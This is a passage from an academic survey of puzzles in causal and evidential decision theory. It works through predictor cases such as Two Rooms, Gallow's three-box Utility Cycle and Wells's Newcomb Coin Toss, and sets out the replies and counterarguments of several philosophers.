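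But it isn't enough for Two Rooms if she treats the 85% as her actual chance of taking the envelope. She then has a 13% chance of leaving Room 2 with nothing and an 87% chance of leaving with at least $40. By her own rule for weighing risks, entering is worth about $30, so she prefers the certain $35.

The defence also depends on the size of the sums. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer describe a version in which the boxes hold $200 between them. With the same attitude to risk, the agent now values at least one box at $50 or more, whatever she thinks the Frustrater predicted. So she won't take the envelope, and she will again choose $35 over a room that guarantees $40.

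A similar defence uses imprecise probabilities. The agent may have good evidence of how reliable the Frustrater is but little evidence of what he predicted. If she judges each box by the worst of the probability assignments she takes seriously, she may take the envelope, just as the cautious buyer kept his dollar. Borchert thinks imprecise probabilities bear on the Frustrater case and on the cases of Ahmed and of Oesterheld and Conitzer. But once the agent is sure she will take the envelope, she has evidence that each box holds $50, so this defence is unstable in the same way.

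### Taking both boxes and the envelope

Spencer concludes that CDT is false, but this doesn't imply that people should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Several philosophers want a theory that recommends taking both boxes there and the envelope here. Borchert and Spencer show that such a theory is hard to find.

Gallow's own theory recommends the envelope in the original case. If the agent plans to take a box, she expects it to hold $40 less than the envelope. If she plans to take the envelope, she expects each box to hold only $10 more. The theory compares these differences, and the larger one favours the envelope. With $200 in the boxes, the second difference rises to $60, so the theory recommends a box. Borchert and Spencer find this odd, because doubling the money doesn't make the boxes any easier to choose between.

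They then combine the version with $200 and a form of Newcomb's problem. The agent can take a box, take the envelope for free, or pay $20 for it. If a second reliable predictor expected her to pay, he added $40 to the envelope and to each box. CDT recommends taking a box, while EDT recommends paying, because people who pay usually finish with $60.

Someone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem has no reason to pay. If she also prefers the envelope to the Frustrater's boxes, it seems she should take the envelope for free. But no weighted average of U and V recommends this. Gallow's theory recommends a box, and Spencer's own theory recommends paying.

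### Evaluating whole plans

Another response changes how the agent evaluates her later choices but keeps the rest of CDT. Under standard CDT, at the door she estimates her pick in Room 2 as an observer would, but once inside she evaluates the boxes with her unconditional probabilities. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, attributes the violation in Two Rooms to this difference and proposes a version of CDT that removes it.

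If she evaluates both acts with her unconditional probabilities, the plan of entering Room 2 and taking the better box is worth at least $50, so she prefers Room 2, as the principle requires. Spencer anticipates this kind of defence. He grants that CDT would favour Room 2 if whole plans were among the agent's options, but denies that they are, since at the door she can only choose a room.

The change brings her preferences into line with the principle, but she still takes a box in Room 2. She therefore leaves with almost nothing if the Frustrater is nearly perfect, and with $26 on average in Spencer's weaker version, whereas she would have had $35 under ordinary CDT. The change also doesn't address Spencer's main complaint, which was about her disposition to take a box.

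Rothfus also proves that treating present and future acts alike doesn't always ensure that the Guaranteed Principle holds. The principle can fail, for example, if entering a room changes what she believes about its contents. Suppose Room 1 still pays $35, and Room 2 contains a single box and an envelope with $40. The box holds $100 if a 90% reliable predictor expected her to enter Room 2, and nothing if he expected her to enter Room 1.

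If she is sure she will enter Room 1, she thinks the box is only 10% likely to be full. If she went into Room 2, she would conditionalise on having done so, become 90% confident that the box was full, and take it. By her present opinions, entering Room 2 and taking the box is worth only $10. Entering Room 2 and taking the envelope is worth $40, but she knows she would abandon that plan. So she takes the $35, even though she uses the same probabilities for both acts.

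She could satisfy the principle by valuing each room by the best plan available in it. Going in and taking the guaranteed sum is always an available plan, so a room that guarantees $40 would be worth at least $40 to her. But this assumes that she can count on carrying out a plan she may later want to abandon. If she can't, she would be choosing a room for the sake of something she knows she won't do.

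### Following an earlier policy

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a modification, which they call policy-CDT, that tells the agent to keep to such plans. Under policy-CDT, the buyer does on Tuesday what he would have committed to do on Monday. He doesn't need a device to bind him, but he must be able to act on Tuesday according to Monday's ranking.

On Monday he compares four policies: paying to cancel the offer, buying B1, buying B2 and buying nothing. Buying nothing is certain to leave him $0.20 better off than paying, so he doesn't pay and avoids the certain loss.

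On Monday, however, his unconditional probabilities make buying one of the boxes look better to him than buying nothing. If he adopts that policy, he loses more on average than the cancellation would have cost him. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that policy-CDT also makes no difference to the original offer, where the buyer has only one choice.

They also doubt that policy-CDT gives sensible advice elsewhere. Suppose that on Thursday an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. On Thursday she thinks it unlikely that any of this will happen. If policy-CDT tells her to follow the policy she would have committed to before her first decision, she should take one box, because a commitment made on Thursday would have influenced Friday's scan. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would be on Saturday,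 and she should take both boxes.

Few causalists will accept that a peppermint can matter so much. Policy-CDT here violates a principle McClennen calls separability, which requires that an agent's choice in a given situation not depend on what other decisions she has faced or might have faced. Meacham's cohesive decision theory avoids dependence on the peppermint by always returning to the agent's initial opinions, but a causalist who follows it has to take one box whenever an early enough commitment would have influenced the prediction.

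It is also unclear whose decisions a policy should cover. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to cancel the offer. The couple share a bank account, hold the same beliefs and follow the same decision theory. If that theory is ordinary CDT, she pays the $0.20 to cancel. Oesterheld and Conitzer can't tell what policy-CDT should recommend, since husband and wife each make only one choice.

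Policy-CDT resembles the theory in Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. Fisher thinks intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He defends his own by arguing that it better serves the purposes for which people use the idea of rationality.

### Resolute choice

An agent capable of McClennen's resolute choice could plan to refuse both offers in Psycho Insurance and then refuse the bet when the time came. In Two Rooms, resolve helps her only if she adopts the right plan, and whether she does depends on when she plans.

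Suppose the Frustrater has already made his prediction. If the agent ranks plans by U, the best plan is to enter Room 2 and take one of the boxes. Following it resolutely will probably leave her with nothing, because she was never tempted to abandon it.

If she makes her plan before he predicts, the plan can influence what he puts in the boxes. As long as he can foresee which plan she will follow, planning to take a box will cause him to leave that box empty. Planning to take the envelope will get her $40, so this is now the best plan by the causalist's own standard.

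To carry out her resolution, she has to take the envelope when she is confident that each box holds $50. According to Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, standard decision theory requires agents to give priority to the perspective they have at the time of decision. From that perspective, she is giving up $10 for nothing, so a causalist who thinks it irrational to carry out an earlier resolution to take one box in Newcomb's problem must also think it irrational for her to take the envelope.

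## Paying to change one's choice among three boxes

Most of the causalist replies so far depend on what the agent believes about the prediction. Gallow's (2022) case Utility Cycle is harder to answer that way. In one version, the agent pays $60 for a box she could have had for free, and paying has the higher causal expected utility both before and after she makes up her mind.

### The three boxes

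The agent must take one of three boxes, A, B or C. The predictor put nothing in the box he expected her to take. He put $100 in the next box in the cycle A, B, C, A, and an invoice for $100 in the remaining one.

| | Expected A | Expected B | Expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

He is right 80% of the time whichever box she takes, and his mistakes are evenly divided between the other two boxes.

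Let a, b and c be her probabilities of taking A, B and C. Her probability that he expected A is 0.8 × a + 0.1 × b + 0.1 × c. Since a, b and c add up to 1, this equals 0.1 + 0.7 × a, and the same holds for the other boxes. Box A gains her $100 if he expected C and costs her $100 if he expected B, so:

U(A) = (0.1 + 0.7 × c) × $100 − (0.1 + 0.7 × b) × $100 = $70 × (c − b)

U(B) = $70 × (a − c)

U(C) = $70 × (b − a)

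When all three boxes are available, none is ratifiable. If she is sure she will take A, then A is worth nothing to her and B is worth $70. If she is sure she will take B, then C is worth $70, and if she is sure she will take C, then A is worth $70. She is in equilibrium only when she thinks she is equally likely to take each box, and then all three are worth nothing to her.

Now suppose that C is off the menu. There is still a 10% chance that the predictor wrongly expected her to take it, but c is zero and b is 1 − a:

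U(A) = $70 × a − $70

U(B) = $70 × a

B is worth $70 more than A, whatever the value of a. B pays $200 less than A if the predictor expected C, so it doesn't causally dominate A. But it pays $100 more in the other two states, which together have a probability of 90% whichever box she takes, so its average advantage is 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70. In the same way, C is worth $70 more than B when those are the only options, and A is worth $70 more than C.

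### A premise that most causalists share

Criticising CDT with this case requires only a weak premise, which Gallow calls Minimal CDT. Under this premise, an agent choosing between two options, X and Y, must take X if X would have the higher causal expected utility both if she were sure she would take X and if she were sure she would take Y.

In Newcomb's problem, this requires the agent to take both boxes. It has no implications when each option looks worse once she has chosen it, as in Death in Damascus, or when each looks better once chosen.

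Causalists who disagree about those unstable cases can therefore agree on Minimal CDT. According to Gallow, those who accept this premise include Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce, who judge acts by the beliefs an agent reaches through deliberation, and critics of orthodox CDT such as Wedgwood, Barnett and Spencer. Gallow also rejects orthodox CDT but accepts the premise, so switching to another version of CDT is unlikely to help.

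### How a third box makes a difference

In a story attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a man offered steak or chicken orders the steak. When the waiter mentions that there is also fish, the man switches to the chicken. He seems to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that if choosing one of two options is impermissible, adding a third option can't make it permissible.

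The causalist seems to violate this principle too. Suppose A is permissible for her when all three boxes are on offer. A is not permissible when the only alternative is B, so adding C has made A permissible, although she isn't taking C. The same argument works for B and C. She can keep the principle if she says that no box is permissible when all three are on offer, as William Harper has said about similar cases. Wedgwood and Barnett reject the principle instead.

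In this case, the required choice also depends on the decision's extensive form, not only on its normal form. Suppose the agent is offered A first, and chooses between B and C only if she refuses it. She knows she would then take C, so her first choice is in effect between A and C, and she must take A. If she is offered B first instead, she knows that after refusing it she would take A over C. Her first choice is then in effect between B and A, and she must take B.

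These verdicts conflict with Gallow's principle that presenting options in stages should not make a permissible choice impermissible. Consider whether she may take B in a single choice among all three:

- If she may, then she may leave A behind, so she should also be free to refuse A when it comes first. Under Minimal CDT, she isn't.
- If she may not, then she must be free to take one of the others and leave B behind, so she should also be free to refuse B when it comes first. Again, she isn't.

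Her desires stay the same throughout, and she learns nothing unexpected.

### The $60 switch

To show that these violations can be expensive, Gallow has the agent choose through an assistant. The prediction now concerns the box the assistant ends up taking for her. She asks for A. The assistant then tells her that C is no longer available, but that for $60 she can change to B. Her options are now worth:

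U(keep A) = $70 × a − $70

U(pay for B) = $70 × a − $60

Paying is better by $10, whatever she thinks she will do. If she is about to keep A, B probably holds $100. If she is about to switch, A probably holds a bill for $100, which she would avoid by switching. The assistant could charge any fee below $70 and paying would still be better.

Knowing about the offer in advance doesn't help her. Whichever box she asks for, the assistant will offer her the next one for $60, and she will pay. She then has an 80% chance of losing only the fee, a 10% chance of losing $160 and a 10% chance of gaining $40, so she loses $60 on average. This is not a Dutch book, since she sometimes comes out ahead, but her sequence of choices is causally dominated. If she asks for A and pays to change to B, she ends up $60 worse off than if she had asked for B and kept it, whatever the predictor expected.

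She still pays if she is cautious, although caution can lead a causalist to decline the Adversarial Offer or take the Frustrater's envelope. If she judges each act by the worst probability assignment she takes seriously, paying is still $10 better, because it is $10 better on every assignment that respects the predictor's 80% record. She also pays if she is averse to risk in the way Solomon describes, squaring her chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If she is sure she will keep A, she values keeping it at −$18 and paying at −$15. If she is sure she will pay, she values keeping A at −$95 and paying at −$78.

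In Gallow's Pay or A, which has no assistant, the agent first decides whether to pay $60. If she pays, she is offered B first and chooses between A and C only if she refuses it. If she doesn't pay, she is offered A first and chooses between B and C only if she refuses it. She knows she would take whichever box came first, so she is in effect choosing between B for $60 and A for free, and again she pays. Paying only changes the order in which the boxes are offered. She could have kept the $60, refused A and then taken B.

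The example of the assistant's offer is less open to objection than Pay or A. In Pay or A, the agent has to predict what she would do after not paying, which she considers irrational, and Schwarz has questioned predictions of this kind. Writers on cyclic preferences have tried to rely on them less. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* describes a way to exploit people with such preferences. It assumes only that they remain rational, and trust themselves to remain rational, at the choice points they can reach by rational moves. The agent gets the assistant's offer whichever box she asks for and has no further choices after it, so she doesn't have to predict anything about unexpected choices.

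### Equal opportunities

When two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers, causalists answer that the one-boxers were offered more money. Gallow argues that they can't give this answer here. One of the three boxes always holds $100, one holds a bill to pay and one is empty, and the agent has an 80% chance of ending up with the empty box. An agent who goes by news value values all three boxes equally, so she keeps the first box she asks for and averages $0. A causalist in the same circumstances loses $60 on average.

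The causalist could still give her usual answer if only the second choice mattered. Suppose the predictor is always right. Someone who keeps A gets $0 and could have made $40 by paying for B. Someone who pays for B loses $60 and would have lost $100 by keeping A, so her options at the second choice are worse. But this difference arises because the assistant has withdrawn C, which held the bill in the first case and the $100 in the second. Before that, each of them could have asked for any of the three boxes and kept it for free. So the causalist has to reply instead that she can't control both of her choices at once.

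### When one decision is part of another

Gallow wants causalists to keep the two principles that Utility Cycle seems to violate. Both principles relate a decision to a larger one that contains it. Gallow first replies that the choice between A and B is not part of the choice among A, B and C.

Some apparent violations are easy to explain this way. When an employee's boss offers her soda or beer, she may choose soda to avoid looking like a drunkard. If the boss also offers whiskey, she may choose beer to avoid looking either too prim or too wild. The offer of whiskey changes what choosing beer would signal, so it is relevant to her choice between beer and soda even though she doesn't choose whiskey.

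Gallow begins with what the paper calls the Simple View, on which a smaller decision is part of a larger one if two things are the same in both:

- how much the agent values each of the shared options in each state
- how likely each state is, given each of the shared options

The whiskey changes how much she values a beer. Box C makes no such change, so on the Simple View the choice between A and B is part of the choice among all three. A causalist needs a further condition to escape the objection.

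One could require that the agent's probabilities for her own acts be the same in both decisions. But when A and B are the only options, their probabilities add up to 1, and they can do so in the larger decision only if she is certain not to take C. The independence principle would then place no constraint on an agent who thought she might take C.

Another possibility is to count two decisions as the same only if the states have the same unconditional probabilities in both. These probabilities usually change as an agent deliberates, so she would face a different decision when she finished than when she began. Gallow finds this hard to make sense of. If it were true, the agent would waste her time deliberating about her present decision, because she would no longer face it when she chose.

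Gallow's own condition, No New Cycles, requires that the extra options in the larger decision not form a cycle of pairwise rational preferences with the original ones. A pairwise rational preference is the preference an agent should have between two options if they were her only ones. In Utility Cycle, the agent should pairwise prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, so adding C creates a cycle. Gallow thinks that the preferences for A over C and C over B give the agent some reason to prefer A to B, which makes C relevant. The two principles then have no implications for the case.

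The condition does not justify every apparent violation. In Fortunate Prediction, an agent chooses among boxes F, F* and G after a predictor with 80% reliability has predicted her choice. If he expected her to take F or F*, each of those boxes holds $50 and G is empty. If he expected her to take G, it holds $60 and the other two are empty. If she thinks she is equally likely to take each box, the probability that he expected F or F* is ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.6. F is then worth $30 and G is worth $24, so orthodox CDT permits her to take F. If F* is removed and she thinks she is equally likely to take F or G, F is worth $25 and G is worth $30, so only G is permissible. Adding F*, a duplicate of F, therefore makes F permissible, and no cycle explains the change.

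Orthodox CDT therefore still violates the independence principle. Gallow's own theory entails Minimal CDT and, given No New Cycles, never violates either principle, so Minimal CDT is compatible with both.

### Support from outside the dispute

No New Cycles would be more convincing if people with no stake in CDT had reason to accept it. Voting theory offers some support, since majorities can also form cycles, with B beating A, C beating B and A beating C. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow adapted a voting rule of Nicolaus Tideman's into a theory of choice. The agent lists her pairwise preferences from strongest to weakest and strikes out any that would complete a cycle with the ones above it. In one example with boxes P, Q and R, she has a reason of strength 115 to prefer P to Q, one of strength 80 to prefer Q to R, and one of strength 15 to prefer R to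 P. She ignores the last and takes P, although she would have taken R if Q had not been available.

Voting theorists have also weakened the independence principle. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) propose a weaker version of Kenneth Arrow's. They prove that this weaker version, together with five axioms that many voting procedures satisfy, singles out one method of determining which candidates defeat which.

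The comparison with voting gives Gallow only limited support. Majorities can form a cycle even if every voter has consistent preferences, so a cycle in an election doesn't show that anyone is irrational. In Utility Cycle, however, all the preferences belong to one person. Because they are equally strong, she has no weakest preference to ignore, and Gallow advises her to be indifferent among the three boxes.

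Another worry is that people with ordinary cyclic preferences could use the same excuse. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean lets the academic swap contracts for a series of small payments, until the academic has the original contract again and is $60 poorer. The academic, too, could claim that a third contract is always relevant to a choice between the other two. Gallow can answer that the condition concerns only preferences that are rational when two options are available, and that the academic's are not. But critics of CDT will say the same about the causalist's preference for the next box, so they can accept No New Cycles and still deny that it applies to Utility Cycle.

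Causalists who judge acts at the end of deliberation could explain why C matters without mentioning cycles. With three boxes, the agent ends up evenly undecided and thinks each prediction equally likely. With only A and B, she ends up sure that she will take B and 80% confident that the predictor expected this. Gallow objected to comparing decisions by their state probabilities because a decision would then change into a different one while she deliberates. Comparing the probabilities she reaches at the end avoids this objection. This approach would still need a rule for problems like Fortunate Prediction, where deliberation can end with different probabilities.

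### Accepting the loss

Gallow concedes that no account of how decisions are related will prevent the agent from losing $60. The second reply is to accept this loss as a tragedy of the commons among her time-slices.

The earlier and later selves disagree here. While the agent is evenly undecided among the three boxes, each has an expected value of $0 to her, so she would rather keep whichever she asks for than pay $60 to exchange it. After she has asked for A and become sure that she will switch, she thinks that she would lose $70 on average by keeping A. The earlier self would prevent the later one from paying if she could do so for free.

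A resolute agent could ask for a box and keep it. In Gallow's view, causalists and evidentialists are equally free to accept or deny that rationality requires resolute choice, so an objection that depends on denying it favours neither side.

### An exchange about choosable plans

In September 2021, shortly before the paper appeared, Gallow raised the case in a comment on a blog post by Schwarz. In the post, Schwarz gave a proof that, under permissive CDT, the rest of a choosable plan remains choosable after the agent has completed part of it. Gallow suggested that the assistant's offer was a counterexample.

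For simplicity, Gallow assumed that the predictor is always right. The agent has six plans, since she can ask for any of the three boxes and then either keep it or pay for the next. Every plan that involves paying is dominated by a plan to ask for the second box and keep it. So if she may choose any plan, it must be one of the three plans to keep a box, or perhaps a random choice among them. But suppose she has asked for A, and let x be her probability of keeping it:

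U(keep A) = $100 × x − $100

U(pay for B) = $100 × x − $60

She should pay no matter what x is, and the same holds if she asked for B or C. So she can't rationally complete any of the plans she might have been permitted to choose.

Schwarz answered that none of the six plans is choosable, because none is ratifiable. The agent should remain evenly undecided among the three plans to keep a box, and his principle doesn't cover indecision. If the predictor can't foresee how her indecision will end, she will still think all three predictions equally likely after she has asked for a box, so she has no reason to pay. If the predictor can foresee it, she has to pay, and Schwarz found this version worrying.

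Gallow then proposed a broader notion of permissibility, on which a plan is also permissible if the agent might carry it out as a result of rational indecision. In this sense, the three plans to keep a box are permissible at the start, but keeping the box is not permissible later. Schwarz agreed that the broader principle appears to fail here.

Schwarz found a similar failure in Psycho Insurance, in the version where the predictor can't foresee how indecision ends. An agent choosing among whole plans may be undecided between two that both end with refusing the bet. But if she makes the choices one at a time and decides not to press the button, she should then accept the bet. Schwarz doesn't think this is serious, because neither plan is the best by CDT's standards. He thinks it would be worse if CDT ranked one plan as the best and then required the agent to depart from it halfway.

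This answer also applies to the three boxes, since CDT doesn't favour any of the plans to keep a box. But the mismatch is more complete here than in Newcomb Insurance with a perfect predictor, where the agent is undecided between two plans and can rationally carry out either. With the boxes, she is undecided among three plans and has to abandon whichever one she has begun when the assistant makes the offer.

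Gallow and Schwarz also discussed an agent who can pick a box at random. Schwarz thought she could choose to do this and keep the result. If the predictor can foresee the result, she should pay to switch once she learns which box she has. Schwarz suggested that this falls outside his principle, which assumes that the agent learns nothing relevant between her choices. Gallow had taken the principle to exclude only unexpected information, and thought an agent who expects to learn what she has done would satisfy that condition. Schwarz liked this formulation but replied that the agent couldn't have foreseen the result of a random choice. He agreed that it was odd for this information to make such a difference.

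He also tentatively thought that she should not pay if she never learns the result. She would then prefer to pay whatever result she learned, but prefer not to pay if she learned none.

Her ignorance probably does not matter in this way. By the time of the second choice, she can no longer influence which box she has, so the states should specify her box as well as the prediction. If she is sure that she will keep her box, whichever it is, she can infer that the next one holds $100, so switching would leave her with $40 after the fee. If she is sure that she will pay, she can infer that her present box holds a bill for $100, so paying $60 to be rid of it saves her $40. She should therefore pay without knowing which box she has. If Schwarz is right that she could choose the random plan at the start, that plan becomes unacceptable once she has a box, even if she has learned nothing about which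 one it is.

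## Whether evidential decision theory faces the same charge

An agent who follows EDT avoids several of the losses described so far. She keeps whichever of Gallow's three boxes she asks for, and because she would buy neither B1 nor B2, Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller can't charge her for cancelling the offer. Causalists answer that in other sequences she will pay to avoid her own later choices, so switching to EDT would only replace one kind of inconsistency with another.

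### Looking into the box first

Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem called Viewcomb, in which the agent may look into the opaque box before deciding how many boxes to take. She must pay a fee, F, to choose without looking. The predictor forecast only how many boxes she would take, and he is right 90% of the time.

| Plan | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | News value |
|---|---|---|---|
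| Look, then take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |
| Look, then take one | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Pay F, take one without looking | $1,000,000 − F | −F | $900,000 − F |

Looking and then taking one box has the highest news value, but an evidentialist can't expect to carry out this plan. Once she has seen inside the opaque box, her choice is no longer evidence about its contents, and taking both boxes gets her an extra $1,000. She can foresee this, so she will pay up to $799,000 not to look.

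The same thing happens if both boxes are transparent and the evidentialist can buy a device that forces her to take only one. If the predictor is equally reliable about people who use the device, she will pay up to $799,000 for it before she sees what the boxes contain, but won't accept it for free afterward. A causalist who can no longer influence the prediction refuses the device both before and after looking.

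The evidentialist's perspective changes when she sees whether there is any money, whereas the causalist in the insurance cases learns only what she has done. Schwarz limits his principles of dynamic consistency to sequences in which no relevant information about the world arrives between the choices, so the evidentialist doesn't violate them here.

This excuse is better than the causalist's, but incomplete. People who change their plans after learning something usually can't predict the change, because it depends on what they learn. But the evidentialist knows in advance that she will take both boxes whether she sees a million dollars or an empty box.

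Her change of mind can be expensive, but it is not a Dutch book. Whoever collects the fee is certain to profit, but she will probably leave with $201,000 even at the highest fee she would accept. But paying the fee and taking one box is causally dominated by looking and taking one box, which leaves her better off by F whatever the box holds. Paying and taking one box also has a lower news value, so she falls short by her own standard as well as the causalist's. Wells points out that evidentialists still finish richer than causalists on average. The only people who do better are those who look and then take one box, and that choice is irrational on both theories.

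EDT can be extended to sequences of choices in two ways, which assign different values to looking. If an evidentialist treats only her next act as evidence, looking is a sign that she will take both boxes, so the opaque box is probably empty. If she treats her whole plan as evidence, planning to look and then take one box is a sign that the opaque box is full. CDT doesn't require a choice between these extensions, because an agent's later acts can't influence what she sees first. Neither extension makes the evidentialist consistent. Under the first, she pays the fee, and under the second, she looks, intending to take one box, and then takes both.

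### Evidence that an agent would pay to avoid

Gallow uses the orphan who can see into the boxes to show what is troubling about paying not to look. The agent is playing on the orphan's behalf and may take only one box. If the predictor expected her to take the box with less money, that box holds $100 and the other holds $110. If he expected her to take the box with more, that box holds $10 and the other is empty. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so the news value of taking the box with less is $90, and that of taking the box with more is $20.

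The game show's producers offer to let the boy tell her what he sees. If he does, she will take the better box, so she values listening at $20. She values refusing at $90, so she refuses. They then threaten to take $60 from the boy unless she listens. Refusing is now worth $90 − $60 = $30 to her, which is still more than $20, so she lets them take his money. Whatever the boxes hold, this leaves him $70 worse off than if she had listened, since he loses the $60 and the extra $10 in the better box. Gallow doesn't think a rational person would behave like this.

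The evidentialist's refusal to listen to the boy conflicts with I. J. Good's theorem that it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if doing so costs next to nothing. But the usual proofs assume that deciding to gather evidence is not evidence about the state of the world. That assumption fails here, because for the evidentialist, listening to the boy is a sign that she will take the better box and therefore that the predictor left less money.

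Causalists sometimes refuse free evidence too. According to *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023), this can happen when the act of learning is "symptomatic", meaning it is evidence of something it doesn't cause. In an example adapted from Patrick Maher, a psychologist, Finkelstein, has put one quarter in a black box and another in a white box. The agent may bet that the black-box quarter lies heads up. She wins both coins if it does and loses $1 if it doesn't. Before deciding, she may look in the white box. Finkelstein left the black-box quarter heads up if he expected her to look.

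Dziurosz-Serafinowicz makes Finkelstein 60% reliable. The causalist's difficulty is easiest to see if Finkelstein is 90% reliable, if he left the quarter tails up when he expected her not to look, and if the white box contains no clue about the black one. Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that she will look, and so 50% likely that the coin is heads up. If she looks, she will conditionalise on having looked and become 90% confident of heads. She will then make the bet, because it will be worth 0.9 × $0.50 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.35. But by her present probabilities it is worth only 0.5 × $0.50 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25. If she doesn't look, she will think heads only 10% likely and decline to bet. So according to CDT she should not look, and she would pay up to $0.25 to avoid looking. An evidentialist would look, because she values looking at $0.35.

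Requiring ratifiable choices helps the causalist somewhat. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that, under plausible assumptions, an agent who can choose whether to learn free evidence will always find learning it ratifiable. So a version of CDT that forbids only unratifiable acts never forbids her to learn. In this example, an agent who is sure she will look expects to gain $0.35 and couldn't do better by not looking.

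But not looking is also ratifiable. If she is sure she won't look, she thinks heads is only 10% likely. Looking would then lead her to make a bet that she now values at 0.1 × $0.50 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.85. Permissive CDT therefore lets her refuse the evidence, while best-equilibrium CDT requires her to look. So a causalist can't use the boy's case to show that only evidentialists avoid free evidence, unless her version of CDT requires looking.

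### A fair coin and a light

In Viewcomb, the evidentialist can at least point to her wealth. She can't do so in Wells's main case, Newcomb Coin Toss. It builds on his simple gamble, in which a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it.

Wells adds a light, which a predictor controls after the coin has settled what is in the box. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expected the agent to take it for free, he turns the light on. If it holds the bill and he expected her to pay, he turns the light off. In the other two cases, he tosses another coin to decide. The agent can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

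If the predictor is always right, the news values are:

| | Light on | Light off | Light not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Take the box for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

When the light is on, paying for the box is a sign that the predictor expected her to pay, in which case the light could be on only if the box held the cheque. When the light is off, taking the box for free is a sign that he expected her to do so, in which case the light could be off only if the box held the bill. Paying therefore has the higher news value whether the light is on or off. It has the lower news value overall because the light is on for 75% of the people who take the box for free but only 25% of those who pay for it. Wells shows that the values are ordered the same way if the predictor is 99% reliable.

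Before seeing the light, the evidentialist wants to take the box for free. She knows that if she looks at the light, she will pay $3,000 for the box and lose $2,000 on average. So she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. The causalist looks, takes the box for free whether the light is on or off, and gains $1,000 on average.

A fair coin determines what is in the box, so the evidentialist can't say that causalists received better offers. Wells concludes that EDT gives irrational advice, and suggests that causalists answer the taunt about their poverty by asking why evidentialists end up poorer when the setup is fair.

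He chose the payoffs so that the causalist's advice would be stable, which it is not in an earlier case of Arntzenius's. In that case, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games, and before each game the agent must bet on one team. Backing the Yankees risks $2 to win $1, and backing the Red Sox risks $1 to win $2. A perfect predictor first tells her whether she will win her bet. Whichever she hears, EDT recommends the Red Sox, because she will either win $2 instead of $1 or lose $1 instead of $2. Evidentialists therefore lose 70 cents a game on average, and Arntzenius thought causalists would back the Yankees and gain 70 cents.

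But suppose a causalist learns that she will lose her bet and is confident that she will back the Yankees. She must then be confident that the Yankees will lose, which gives her a reason to back the Red Sox instead. Wells shows that a causalist who foresees this would pay to silence the predictor, just as an evidentialist would. In Newcomb Coin Toss, the causalist does not have this problem, because taking the box for free causally dominates paying for it.

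An evidentialist could blame her loss on her inability to bind herself. If she could commit to looking at the light and then taking the box for free, she would do as well as the causalist. Wells answers that the causalist can't bind herself either, so this can't explain why the evidentialist does worse. The answer is reasonable, but causalists can't easily use it, because in Psycho Insurance an evidentialist who is equally unable to bind herself leaves the button alone and probably wins $0.50, while a causalist may press it and lose $0.50.

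### Whether the comparison is fair

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed denies that Wells has presented any decision problem in which evidentialists do worse than causalists despite having the same opportunities. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each, though evidentialists typically have better opportunities. He also gives a case in which causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists but end up poorer.

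Weatherson (2024) explains in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that Ahmed objects to the comparison because the two agents have different evidence about what will happen if they look at the light. When they decide whether to pay $2,000, the evidentialist knows that she will follow EDT later, and the causalist knows that she will follow CDT.

The numbers partly support this complaint. At the first stage, the evidentialist chooses between average losses of $1,000 and $2,000, and she takes the smaller. A causalist who expected to become an evidentialist before seeing the light would do the same. At the second stage, among people who see the light on, those who pay for the box average $3,000 and those who take it for free average $2,667. Paying also does better on average when the light is off. So if Ahmed compares only people who have the same information, evidentialists don't do worse at either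 stage.

Weatherson objects that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different evidence about what will happen in Newcomb's problem, because a one-boxer thinks the opaque box is full and a two-boxer thinks it is empty. If this difference makes it unfair to compare their earnings, then evidentialists must stop arguing against causal decision theory on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer.

Causalists have a similar reason not to rely on Wells's argument. As Gallow points out, a causalist who pays to exchange one of the three boxes, or who pays in Pay or A, also ends up poorer than other people in the same circumstances. If being poorer in a fair environment refutes EDT, it should refute CDT as well.

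Weatherson offers another case against evidentialists to which Ahmed's complaint doesn't apply. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has already predicted her strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. If her announcement gives him no useful information, or surprises him, he guesses at random. Her payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
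|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, everyone should announce "Up", and the demon knows this. If it lands tails, an agent whose strategy is to announce "Up" either way averages 34, since the demon can't tell how the coin landed. An agent whose strategy is to announce "Down" after tails reveals the result and gets 44, so EDT recommends "Down" after tails. The demon then always guesses correctly, and the evidentialist averages (40 + 44) / 2 = 42 over the whole game.

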